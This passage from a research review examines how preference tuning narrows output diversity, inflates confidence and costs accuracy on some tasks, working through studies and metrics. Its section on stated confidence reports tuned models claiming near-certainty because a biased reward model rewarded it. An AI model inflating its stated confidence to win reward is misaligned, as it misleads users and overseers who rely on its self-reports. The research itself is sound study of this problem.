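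The paper attributes about 83% of the diversity loss on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, to real narrowing. The share is 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on the programming test MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. However, the paper's own averages imply a higher share for MBPP. From the base model to the finished Think model, embedding distance on MBPP fell by 0.202 over all outputs and by 0.132 over correct ones, which makes 65% of the loss real narrowing. The same calculation gives 62% for the finished Instruct model. The share for MBPP is therefore uncertain, but IFEval has the largest share and HumanEval the smallest by either calculation.

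The difference between those two tests makes sense. An IFEval answer is correct if it meets the prompt's formal constraints, so its content can be almost anything. In HumanEval, the program must have one specified behaviour, and the base model rarely succeeded, so most of its variety consisted of programs that didn't work.

Narrowing also reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and keeping the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the finished Think model's score by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little to gain anyway.

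A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and a Think model answering without reasoning, which were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers differed from one another about twice as much as the Think model's, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Stories, random choices and metaphors

Variety matters most on tasks with no single right answer, such as story writing. On that task, the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models, and embedding distance fell by 63%. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The finished models therefore wrote better individual stories, but a set of 16 contained far fewer distinct stories.

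Supervised training caused most of the rise in win rate and most of the loss of diversity. The supervised Instruct model won 93% of its comparisons with the base model and had lost 49% of the base model's embedding distance. DPO and reinforcement learning removed another 14 percentage points of embedding distance and raised the win rate by 4 points. A win rate of 93% leaves little room for improvement, so the figures may understate how much the later stages improved the stories. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's diversity on this task but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

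Other model families also lose variety in supervised training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. They measured Self-BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt. For Mistral-12B, overlap between short stories rose from 11.4 to 22.5, while a judge's quality rating rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. Four of the other five models changed similarly. The exception, Qwen-3-8B, still tried to reason step by step because of its earlier training.

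On a second set of short prompts, overlap rose for all six models, with Mistral's rising from 12.7 to 44.5. But the Olmo models' wording became more varied on open-ended tasks, at least by the n-gram measure that Karouzos and colleagues used. The range of content can therefore narrow while the wording becomes either more or less repetitive.

For some tasks, the right amount of variety is known exactly. A model asked repeatedly for a random number from 1 to 10 should give each number equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, the only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to play each move a third of the time. If a player plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter.

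West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models did better than their tuned versions on tasks that require randomness or creativity. When asked for random numbers, the tuned models picked 7 too often, and in some game states their moves became almost fully predictable. In creative writing, they favoured pleasant text over original text. Models with higher scores on common benchmarks also tended to do worse on these tasks. The random-number and game results are particularly clear evidence of lost diversity because they don't depend on an embedding model or a judge's taste.

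Different companies' models can also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended queries taken from real chatbot conversations. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. These figures don't show how much of the similarity came from tuning, because they don't compare the models with their own base versions.

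A similarity of 0.8 is also less striking than it first seems. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated queries, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same query share a topic and usually a style, even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the original data and found that same-prompt answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers had converged, but less than a comparison with unrelated queries suggests.

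One prompt in *Artificial Hivemind* asked for a metaphor about time. A plot of the answers shows two prominent groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Of 750 answers they collected from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river.

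Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other prompts would probably give less extreme results. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody knows how often people would choose it. The researchers gathered a small set of human answers to three prompts but didn't use it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

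Tuned models can still produce the answers that training made rare. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. With the strongest rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, that share fell to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

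### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Human raters may contribute to the loss of diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar text, which it calls typicality bias. When two answers are equally good, raters more often choose the more familiar one, and preference tuning then makes the model more likely to produce it.

Even a slight bias among raters could reduce diversity. Suppose a model chooses evenly among four equally good names for a cat, and raters prefer the most familiar name to each of the others 55% of the time. A reward model that matches these preferences scores the familiar name 0.2 higher than the others, so always choosing it raises the average reward by 0.15. With the β that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the KL penalty for this change is only 0.028, much less than the gain in reward.

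Typicality bias can't explain losses during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons. In Olmo 3, a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, so human taste can't have directly affected those choices, although the judge model could have the same bias. Typicality bias more plausibly explains losses in models tuned mainly on human choices.

### Diversity among usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*) built quality into their diversity score because varied but useless answers don't help a user who wants several good ones. They compared base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

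Their programming test has 108 prompts, each of which describes the input to a program but leaves the program's purpose open. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results on all the inputs, however different their code looks. The simplest version of the score is

$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs generated}}$$

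Suppose a base model writes 16 programs. Only four are valid, but each does something different, so the model scores 4/16, or 0.25. A tuned model also writes 16 programs, and 14 are valid. Those 14 do seven different things, so it scores 7/16, or about 0.44. The tuned model's valid programs are more repetitive, but it still gives the user more distinct ones.

Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models were less diverse than the others. But they produced so many more valid programs that they had higher combined scores than both the base and the supervised models. For their main comparisons, Shypula and colleagues used a pairwise version of the score, whose definition also counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so broken programs can still add to a model's score.

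Their results also suggest that functional diversity, Jain and colleagues' term for differences that a user would find meaningful, can survive preference tuning. For an open-ended programming task, what the program does is a reasonable guide to these differences. Preference tuning, especially reinforcement learning, was associated with more uniform wording and syntax in the code but no loss of variety in what the programs did. The study compared finished models that different developers had trained on different data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

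For stories, a judge model rated quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1, and each pair of stories scored

$$q_1\times q_2\times(1-\text{similarity})$$

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two quality ratings. Suppose two base-model stories each have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.4. They score 0.054. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.192, more than three times as much, although they differ only half as much. Quality enters the formula twice, so doubling it for both stories quadruples the score. On this measure too, the preference-tuned models did better than the base and supervised ones.

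Karouzos and colleagues measure the distance between correct answers, which is how much two usable answers differ. Shypula and colleagues' combined score also depends on how many usable answers a model produces from a fixed number of attempts, so preference tuning can raise that score while lowering the distance between correct answers.

Even so, a rise in the number of usable answers doesn't always make up for narrowing. On IFEval, about 45% of the Olmo base model's answers met the constraints, or roughly seven out of 16. Those correct answers had a Vendi Score of 3.2, meaning they were as diverse as 3.2 entirely different answers. The finished models met the constraints about 80% of the time, but their larger sets of correct answers scored only 2.1 to 2.3. On HumanEval, where the base model usually failed, correct programs scored 1.5 for the base model and 1.6 for the Instruct model after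 DPO. As with other quality-filtered scores, each model's average covers a slightly different set of prompts.

For stories, which model offers more variety depends on how good a story has to be to be usable. Sixteen stories from the Olmo base model were as varied as 6.9 entirely different stories, compared with 2.6 for sixteen from a finished model. If all the stories were usable, the base model would offer more than twice as much variety. If only two of the base model's stories were usable, they could count as at most two different stories, so the finished model would offer more if all of its stories were usable.

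## Does preference tuning make language models overconfident?

A model that gives the same answer on every try looks certain but may be wrong every time. Finished chat models are usually much more overconfident than the base models they came from. It is less clear how much of this comes from preference tuning, because most comparisons measure the combined effect of all the training after the base model, and the few that isolate the preference stage give mixed results.

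### Scoring confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(b)-\operatorname{conf}(b)\big|$$

*N* is the number of answers, *B* the number of bins and *n_b* the number of answers in bin *b*. The other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence of the answers in that bin. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence in each, and five are right. All ten fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.5 − 0.9|, or 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the model had been 10% confident in each answer, because ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction.

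The ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 82% confidence, all right, and 50 with 88% confidence, of which 35 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers share a bin with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.18. Bins with few answers can instead inflate the ECE by chance. For a perfectly calibrated model that is 50% confident, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin of ten answers is 0.12. Papers also use different kinds of bins. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, while *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses bins of equal width.

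ECE also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of chemistry questions right. It is badly calibrated on both subjects, but its ECE on an equal mix of the two is 0. Harder tests can also raise the ECE of a model whose confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on calibration error alone, it drifted towards random guessing among four options, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. The Brier score catches this kind of failure. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* in each answer and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

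$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

In the ten-answer example, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.41. A model that was 50% confident in all ten answers would score 0.25. A model that was 100% confident in the five right answers and 0% confident in the five wrong ones would score a perfect 0. Both of these models have an ECE of 0, but only the second has higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

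The Brier score also doesn't reward overstated confidence. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model's confidence is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so the expected score is best when *p* equals *q*.

Many papers add a third measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so a model can have a good AUROC even if its ECE is very poor.

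### Where the confidence comes from

On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually calculate a model's confidence in an option by dividing the probability of its letter by the total for all the option letters. If a model gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.09, and C and D 0.03 each, its confidence in A is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. This doesn't work for open-ended questions, because the model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer versions of the same answer. Xie and colleagues therefore ask the model whether its answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

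A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number, such as 8 out of 10. Ordinary users can see this, but they rarely see token probabilities. Stated confidence is generated text, so training can change it without changing the probabilities behind the answer.

The third source is agreement among repeated samples. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question and have another model reduce each to a short standard form. The confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

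### Base models against finished models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two plots comparing confidence and accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after all later training (post-training). The plots count the model's confidence in every option, which tends to give a smaller error than counting only its confidence in the chosen one. For a version of Llama 3.1 that Xiao and colleagues tested, the ECE was 0.095 when counting every option and 0.195 when counting only the chosen one.

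Hu and colleagues made the same comparison for seven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question:

| Model | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
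| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, but ECE rose at least fivefold in every model. If the tuned Gemma-3-12B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93%, on questions it mostly got wrong. Hu and colleagues measured the Gemma models' confidence directly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that it rose from around 40% before tuning to over 90% after. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also plots several post-trained models on MMLU, and all of them have confidence well above their accuracy.

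Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar result when they measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. They tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any style of answer.

They also suggest why base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them for calibration directly. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a group of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from those answers. Pretraining rewards this kind of improvement, so it should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct. To make the correction, though, the model has to predict how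 likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

That condition fails when a model works through a problem step by step, because it can't predict beforehand what answer its reasoning will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering. Researchers who compare a base model answering directly with a tuned model that reasons first could therefore mistake an effect of the reasoning for an effect of tuning.

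None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean all alignment-related post-training, including the preference stage. Attributing the damage to one stage requires comparing the models from just before and just after it.

### The preference stage alone

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) took a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and trained it further with DPO. They then compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the answer options on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The DPO model was clearly worse calibrated on both. They attribute this to the training objective, which can turn a modest majority preference into near-certainty.

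Xiao and colleagues studied four models after DPO or RLHF. The models had ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mixture of multiple-choice tests. These figures don't show what is typical, because the researchers picked models with notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by briefly training each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On a science test that was not part of this training, ECE fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval changed by no more than 1.3 points, so the overconfidence wasn't what made judges prefer their answers. Calibration was measured only on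 multiple-choice questions, though, so the repair may not extend to open ones.

Xie and colleagues compared training methods on identical data. They gave Qwen3-4B further training on seven tests, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
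| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper reports that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The starting model was already overconfident because it had been through reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to imitate correct answers improves its calibration, and that GRPO and DPO on the same data improve it much less. It can't show that either method caused the original overconfidence.

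Xie and colleagues ran a second experiment to show how the damage affects a working system. They let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's searches only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. The supervised version's searches rose from 2% to 84% of questions, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often it searched. At one setting, it searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching on all of them.

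### When every sample agrees

Some systems flag doubtful answers by checking whether repeated samples agree. Suppose a base model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and outputs Canberra six times and Sydney four times. The system can flag that disagreement. If a tuned model outputs Sydney all ten times, the check misses the error, because the samples agree as fully as they would on a question the model always answers correctly.

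*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens by drawing ten answers from the tuned Qwen3-14B to each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions, at temperature 1. A program grouped two answers together if they shared enough of their pairs of adjacent characters. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

On those questions, any score based on disagreement is zero for right and wrong answers alike, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, still did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.603. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.548 for a disagreement score that required about eleven times as much computing. Neither score is good at finding errors on this test.

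Liu then compared training stages in three families of models, using 200 of the questions. The table gives the share of questions with a single group, followed by the average number of groups out of ten:

| Family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.26) | Not available | 28.5% (3.58) |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | 0.0% (9.28) | 1.5% (8.63) | 4.0% (8.01) |
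| Llama-3.1-8B to Tülu 3 | 0.0% (9.46) | 0.0% (9.02) | 0.5% (9.31) |

Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, but these figures support that only weakly. In the Zephyr line, where the last stage was DPO, that stage raised the number of single-group questions from three to eight out of 200, but the average number of groups fell about as much in supervised fine-tuning as in DPO. In the Tülu 3 line, where the last stage included both DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the average rose slightly in that stage. Qwen3 has by far the largest collapse, but its developer has not published the intermediate model needed to tell which stage it happened in.

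Token entropy is better evidence of a DPO effect. In the Zephyr line, it fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 during DPO. The model's probability became more concentrated on a few likely tokens at each step, though its ten answers still usually differed in wording.

The collapse is also smaller when answers are longer. Most of the tests capped answers at 40 tokens. When Liu raised the cap on 50 questions, the share of questions with a single group of answers fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so part of this fall is due to how collapse is measured.

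Grouping the original answers by embedding instead raised the share of questions with a single group from 40% to 79%. The higher figure is less certain, because two embedding models that Liu compared on 50 questions produced group counts with a correlation of only 0.03. These results suggest that sampling can fail badly as a warning signal for some tuned models on short factual questions, so developers who rely on it should test it on the model they use.

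### Does asking the model help?

Early evidence suggested that tuned models could still report their uncertainty when asked. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their own probabilities, often cutting the ECE by about half. The researchers couldn't access token probabilities for many of these models, so they estimated them from repeated samples. If tuning had made the samples too uniform, the comparison would have favoured stated confidence.

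Stated confidence can be badly inflated even when it is the better of two poor measures. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the supervised models gave a range of scores, while the versions tuned with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near 10.

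Leng and colleagues traced overconfidence partly to the reward model. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. A language model trained on such a reward can increase its reward by stating higher confidence, without improving its answers.

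They then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. These are the results on CommonsenseQA when the model answered directly. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 100% |
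| The same prompts, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of the twelve tests by Leng and colleagues, although they write that it made calibration worse. Llama's confidence rose a little, but its accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. With Mistral-7B, ECE rose in five of the six direct-answer tests, always by less than 0.02. The supervised models were already very overconfident, and ordinary PPO changed their ECE much less than you would expect from the rise in the Hu comparison.

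The model in the third row, whose training rewarded the stated confidence number itself, claimed almost complete confidence in everything. On school maths problems, where it got only 10% of direct answers right, its accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, which means it claimed full confidence every time. The fourth row is for the same prompts with a reward model retrained to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Since only the reward model changed, the difference between these rows is good evidence that the reward model's bias raises stated confidence. The correction helped much less on the maths problems, where ECE fell only from 0.895 to 0.839.

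Simpler forms of self-assessment can fail too. In one of Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, a tuned model judged 89.7% of its answers to be true, but only 41.9% were correct. The AUROC of this judgement was 0.427, so the model tended to be slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On school maths, the judgement's AUROC rose to 0.608, still below the 0.724 for token entropy. Liu's test measures ranking and the Tian study measured calibration, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But Liu's and Leng's results together mean that developers can't assume stated confidence is the more reliable signal.

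### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary exam-style grading could teach a model to sound sure even without biased raters. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

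Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on them, gets six right and scores 76, but also gives 24 wrong answers. Developers who select and train models for higher benchmark scores will end up with the second model.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75.

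The argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why they overstate their confidence. If grading ignores confidence, a model that guesses and adds that it is only 20% sure gets the same mark as it would for the guess alone, so the grading neither rewards nor discourages exaggeration.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests whether the choice of reward affects overconfidence by training Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems with several rewards. A reward for correctness alone left the model overconfident. Two rewards based on the Brier score, which penalise a model for stating more or less confidence than its accuracy justifies, left it well calibrated. Results were similar for two other small models and other datasets, except in one case where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.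 These rewards depended on known correct answers, which human preference data for advice or stories can't supply.

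## Does preference tuning cost language models accuracy, faithfulness or clear prose?

Preference tuning can make a language model worse at following instructions and at school maths, even though developers use it largely to make models do what people ask. Researchers have also reported that models become less faithful to a source, worse at predicting human behaviour and less readable. Most of those results come from supervised training or from all the later training stages together, so they are weaker evidence about preference tuning itself.

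### Worse at following instructions

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between assistant answers that dates from 2022. Its helpfulness part has 43,835 training pairs. Their alignment score is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They also ran five ability tests, including IFEval, GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (programming):

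| Helpfulness pairs used | Alignment score | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.64 | 80.55 | 84.91 | 66.46 | 76.86 |
| All | 65.40 | 70.68 | 76.27 | 62.80 | 71.51 |
| Random 5% | 64.80 | 80.20 | 83.17 | 59.15 | 74.77 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN, their method | 66.25 | 78.48 | 85.60 | 64.63 | 76.00 |

Training on all the pairs taught the model which answers people find helpful and raised its alignment score by 3.76 points. But the model became less likely to follow instructions such as keeping to a word limit or leaving out commas, and its IFEval score fell by almost 10 points. Its GSM8K score fell by almost 9.

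The random subset, about 2,200 pairs, kept 84% of the gain in alignment score with 39% of the average loss, and IFEval hardly changed. The other 95% of the pairs added only 0.6 points to the alignment score, so most of the fall in IFEval came with little improvement in alignment. However, both runs made three passes through their data, so the full set took about 1,000 updates and the subset only about 50. The experiment can't show whether the extra pairs or the extra training caused the losses, and stopping the full run early might have worked just as well.

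Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were less encouraging. A random 5% kept 58% of the alignment gain on the helpfulness pairs and 43% on a separate harmlessness set, with about half the loss in each case. The gain and the loss shrank roughly together, as they would in a real tradeoff.

The alignment score only measures how well the model ranks answers it didn't write, so a higher score doesn't prove that people would like the model's own answers better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been preference-tuned, and the answers in HH-RLHF came from older models. Part of the loss may therefore come from training a newer model on weaker text.

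### Which pairs do the damage?

BALIGN gives each pair a risk score based on three features and keeps the pairs with the lowest scores.

1. The reference margin is the difference between the average log probability per token of the preferred answer *y_w* and that of the rejected answer *y_l*, under the model before training:

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

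If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the right answer and has little to learn. A large negative margin means training has to reverse a strong tendency, which takes large changes to the weights. BALIGN penalises both, with a heavier penalty on positive margins for the two models tested.

2. The length difference is the gap between the two answers' token counts. BALIGN penalises large gaps in either direction.

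3. The vocabulary overlap measures how similar a pair's words are to those in a sample of the ability tests, with more weight on distinctive words. BALIGN penalises high overlap.

The method rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, with an adjustable weight on the third.

Answer length affects the DPO loss because DPO adds up log ratios over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer's log ratio rises by 3 and the rejected one's by 1, so the loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

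To test each feature, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by risk and trained a separate Llama model on each group. The model trained on the least risky margins lost 0.08 points of average ability and gained 3.33 points of alignment. The one trained on the riskiest margins lost 3.48 points and gained only 1.75, so a developer can drop those pairs without sacrificing ability or alignment. The loss rose from 0.38 points in the group with the smallest length differences to 2.19 in the group with the largest, while the gain barely changed. Higher vocabulary overlap hardly affected the loss but reduced the gain from 3.80 to 1.67, so it seems to hinder learning more than it causes forgetting.

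With all three features combined, training on the 5% of the data that BALIGN selected matched or beat the full dataset's alignment gain for both models on both kinds of pair, with less than a fifth of the average loss. On IFEval, though, the random subset scored higher than BALIGN's in three of the four comparisons and almost the same in the other. BALIGN's benefit came mainly from maths and programming, so for instruction adherence, training on less data worked as well as selecting the data carefully.

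### One task ruined, another untouched

An average over several tests can hide which ones got worse. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings and then tested it on three narrow tasks. In 378 of the pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one a shorter version without its figures, dates and references. In the other 171, the model had to call the right software tool instead of a wrong one.

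The training used a variant of DPO that averages log probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, so that long answers don't win by length alone. It also included a supervised term that keeps the preferred answers likely:

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.5\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big)-0.5\,\ell(y_w)$$

Here ℓ is the average log probability per token, and *r* is how much ℓ has changed since the start of preference tuning. These are the average results of eight runs with different random seeds:

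| Task | Required output | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date in JSON, a structured data format | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Tool call | A tool name and its inputs in JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean the test was too small, so Yuan set a stricter rule before most of the runs. A task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for its change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Extraction passed, but tool calls narrowly failed because one interval extended to −5.31 points. Routing got worse in every run, by 17 to 45 points.

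The errors in routing changed during training. Partway through, about 20% of the outputs broke the format, often with invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end that share had fallen to 11%, but the share with a valid but wrong label had risen from 15% early in training to 26%. A test of formatting alone would have detected the improvement in format but missed the increase in wrong labels.

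The scoring method also made a large difference. At the same midpoint, extraction accuracy was 62% under exact matching, because many outputs had "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1" or the reverse. Treating the two as equal raised the score to 99%.

At least 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Yuan suggests that routing declined most because its short labels are least like the long analyses in the training data. With three tasks this is only a guess. Extraction had no training pairs of its own either, but at least half of its questions involved a company and section that also appeared in the preference data, which may have helped. Every run included the supervised term, so the damage could come from that term or from DPO. The experiment covers one small model, with changes to only 8 of its 32 layers and preferences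 that another model helped to write. It still shows that a preference run can leave one skill intact and badly damage another that a general benchmark might not test.

### Instructions against sources

Preference tuning can make a model more faithful to a source, as it did with InstructGPT. The best-known evidence that following instructions can conflict with being faithful to a source comes from supervised training.

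Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from given passages, then trained it on general instructions and conversations. After the second stage, GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. On summaries and full-sentence answers, faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as measured by an inference classifier that checks whether the passage supports each sentence. Overlap with the reference answers, a more common measure, hardly changed (0.34 to 0.32), so it would not have revealed the drop in faithfulness.

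Length explains only part of the loss in faithfulness. Instruction training made answers longer, and longer answers have more room for unsupported claims. But faithfulness also fell, though by less, among answers no longer than the reference.

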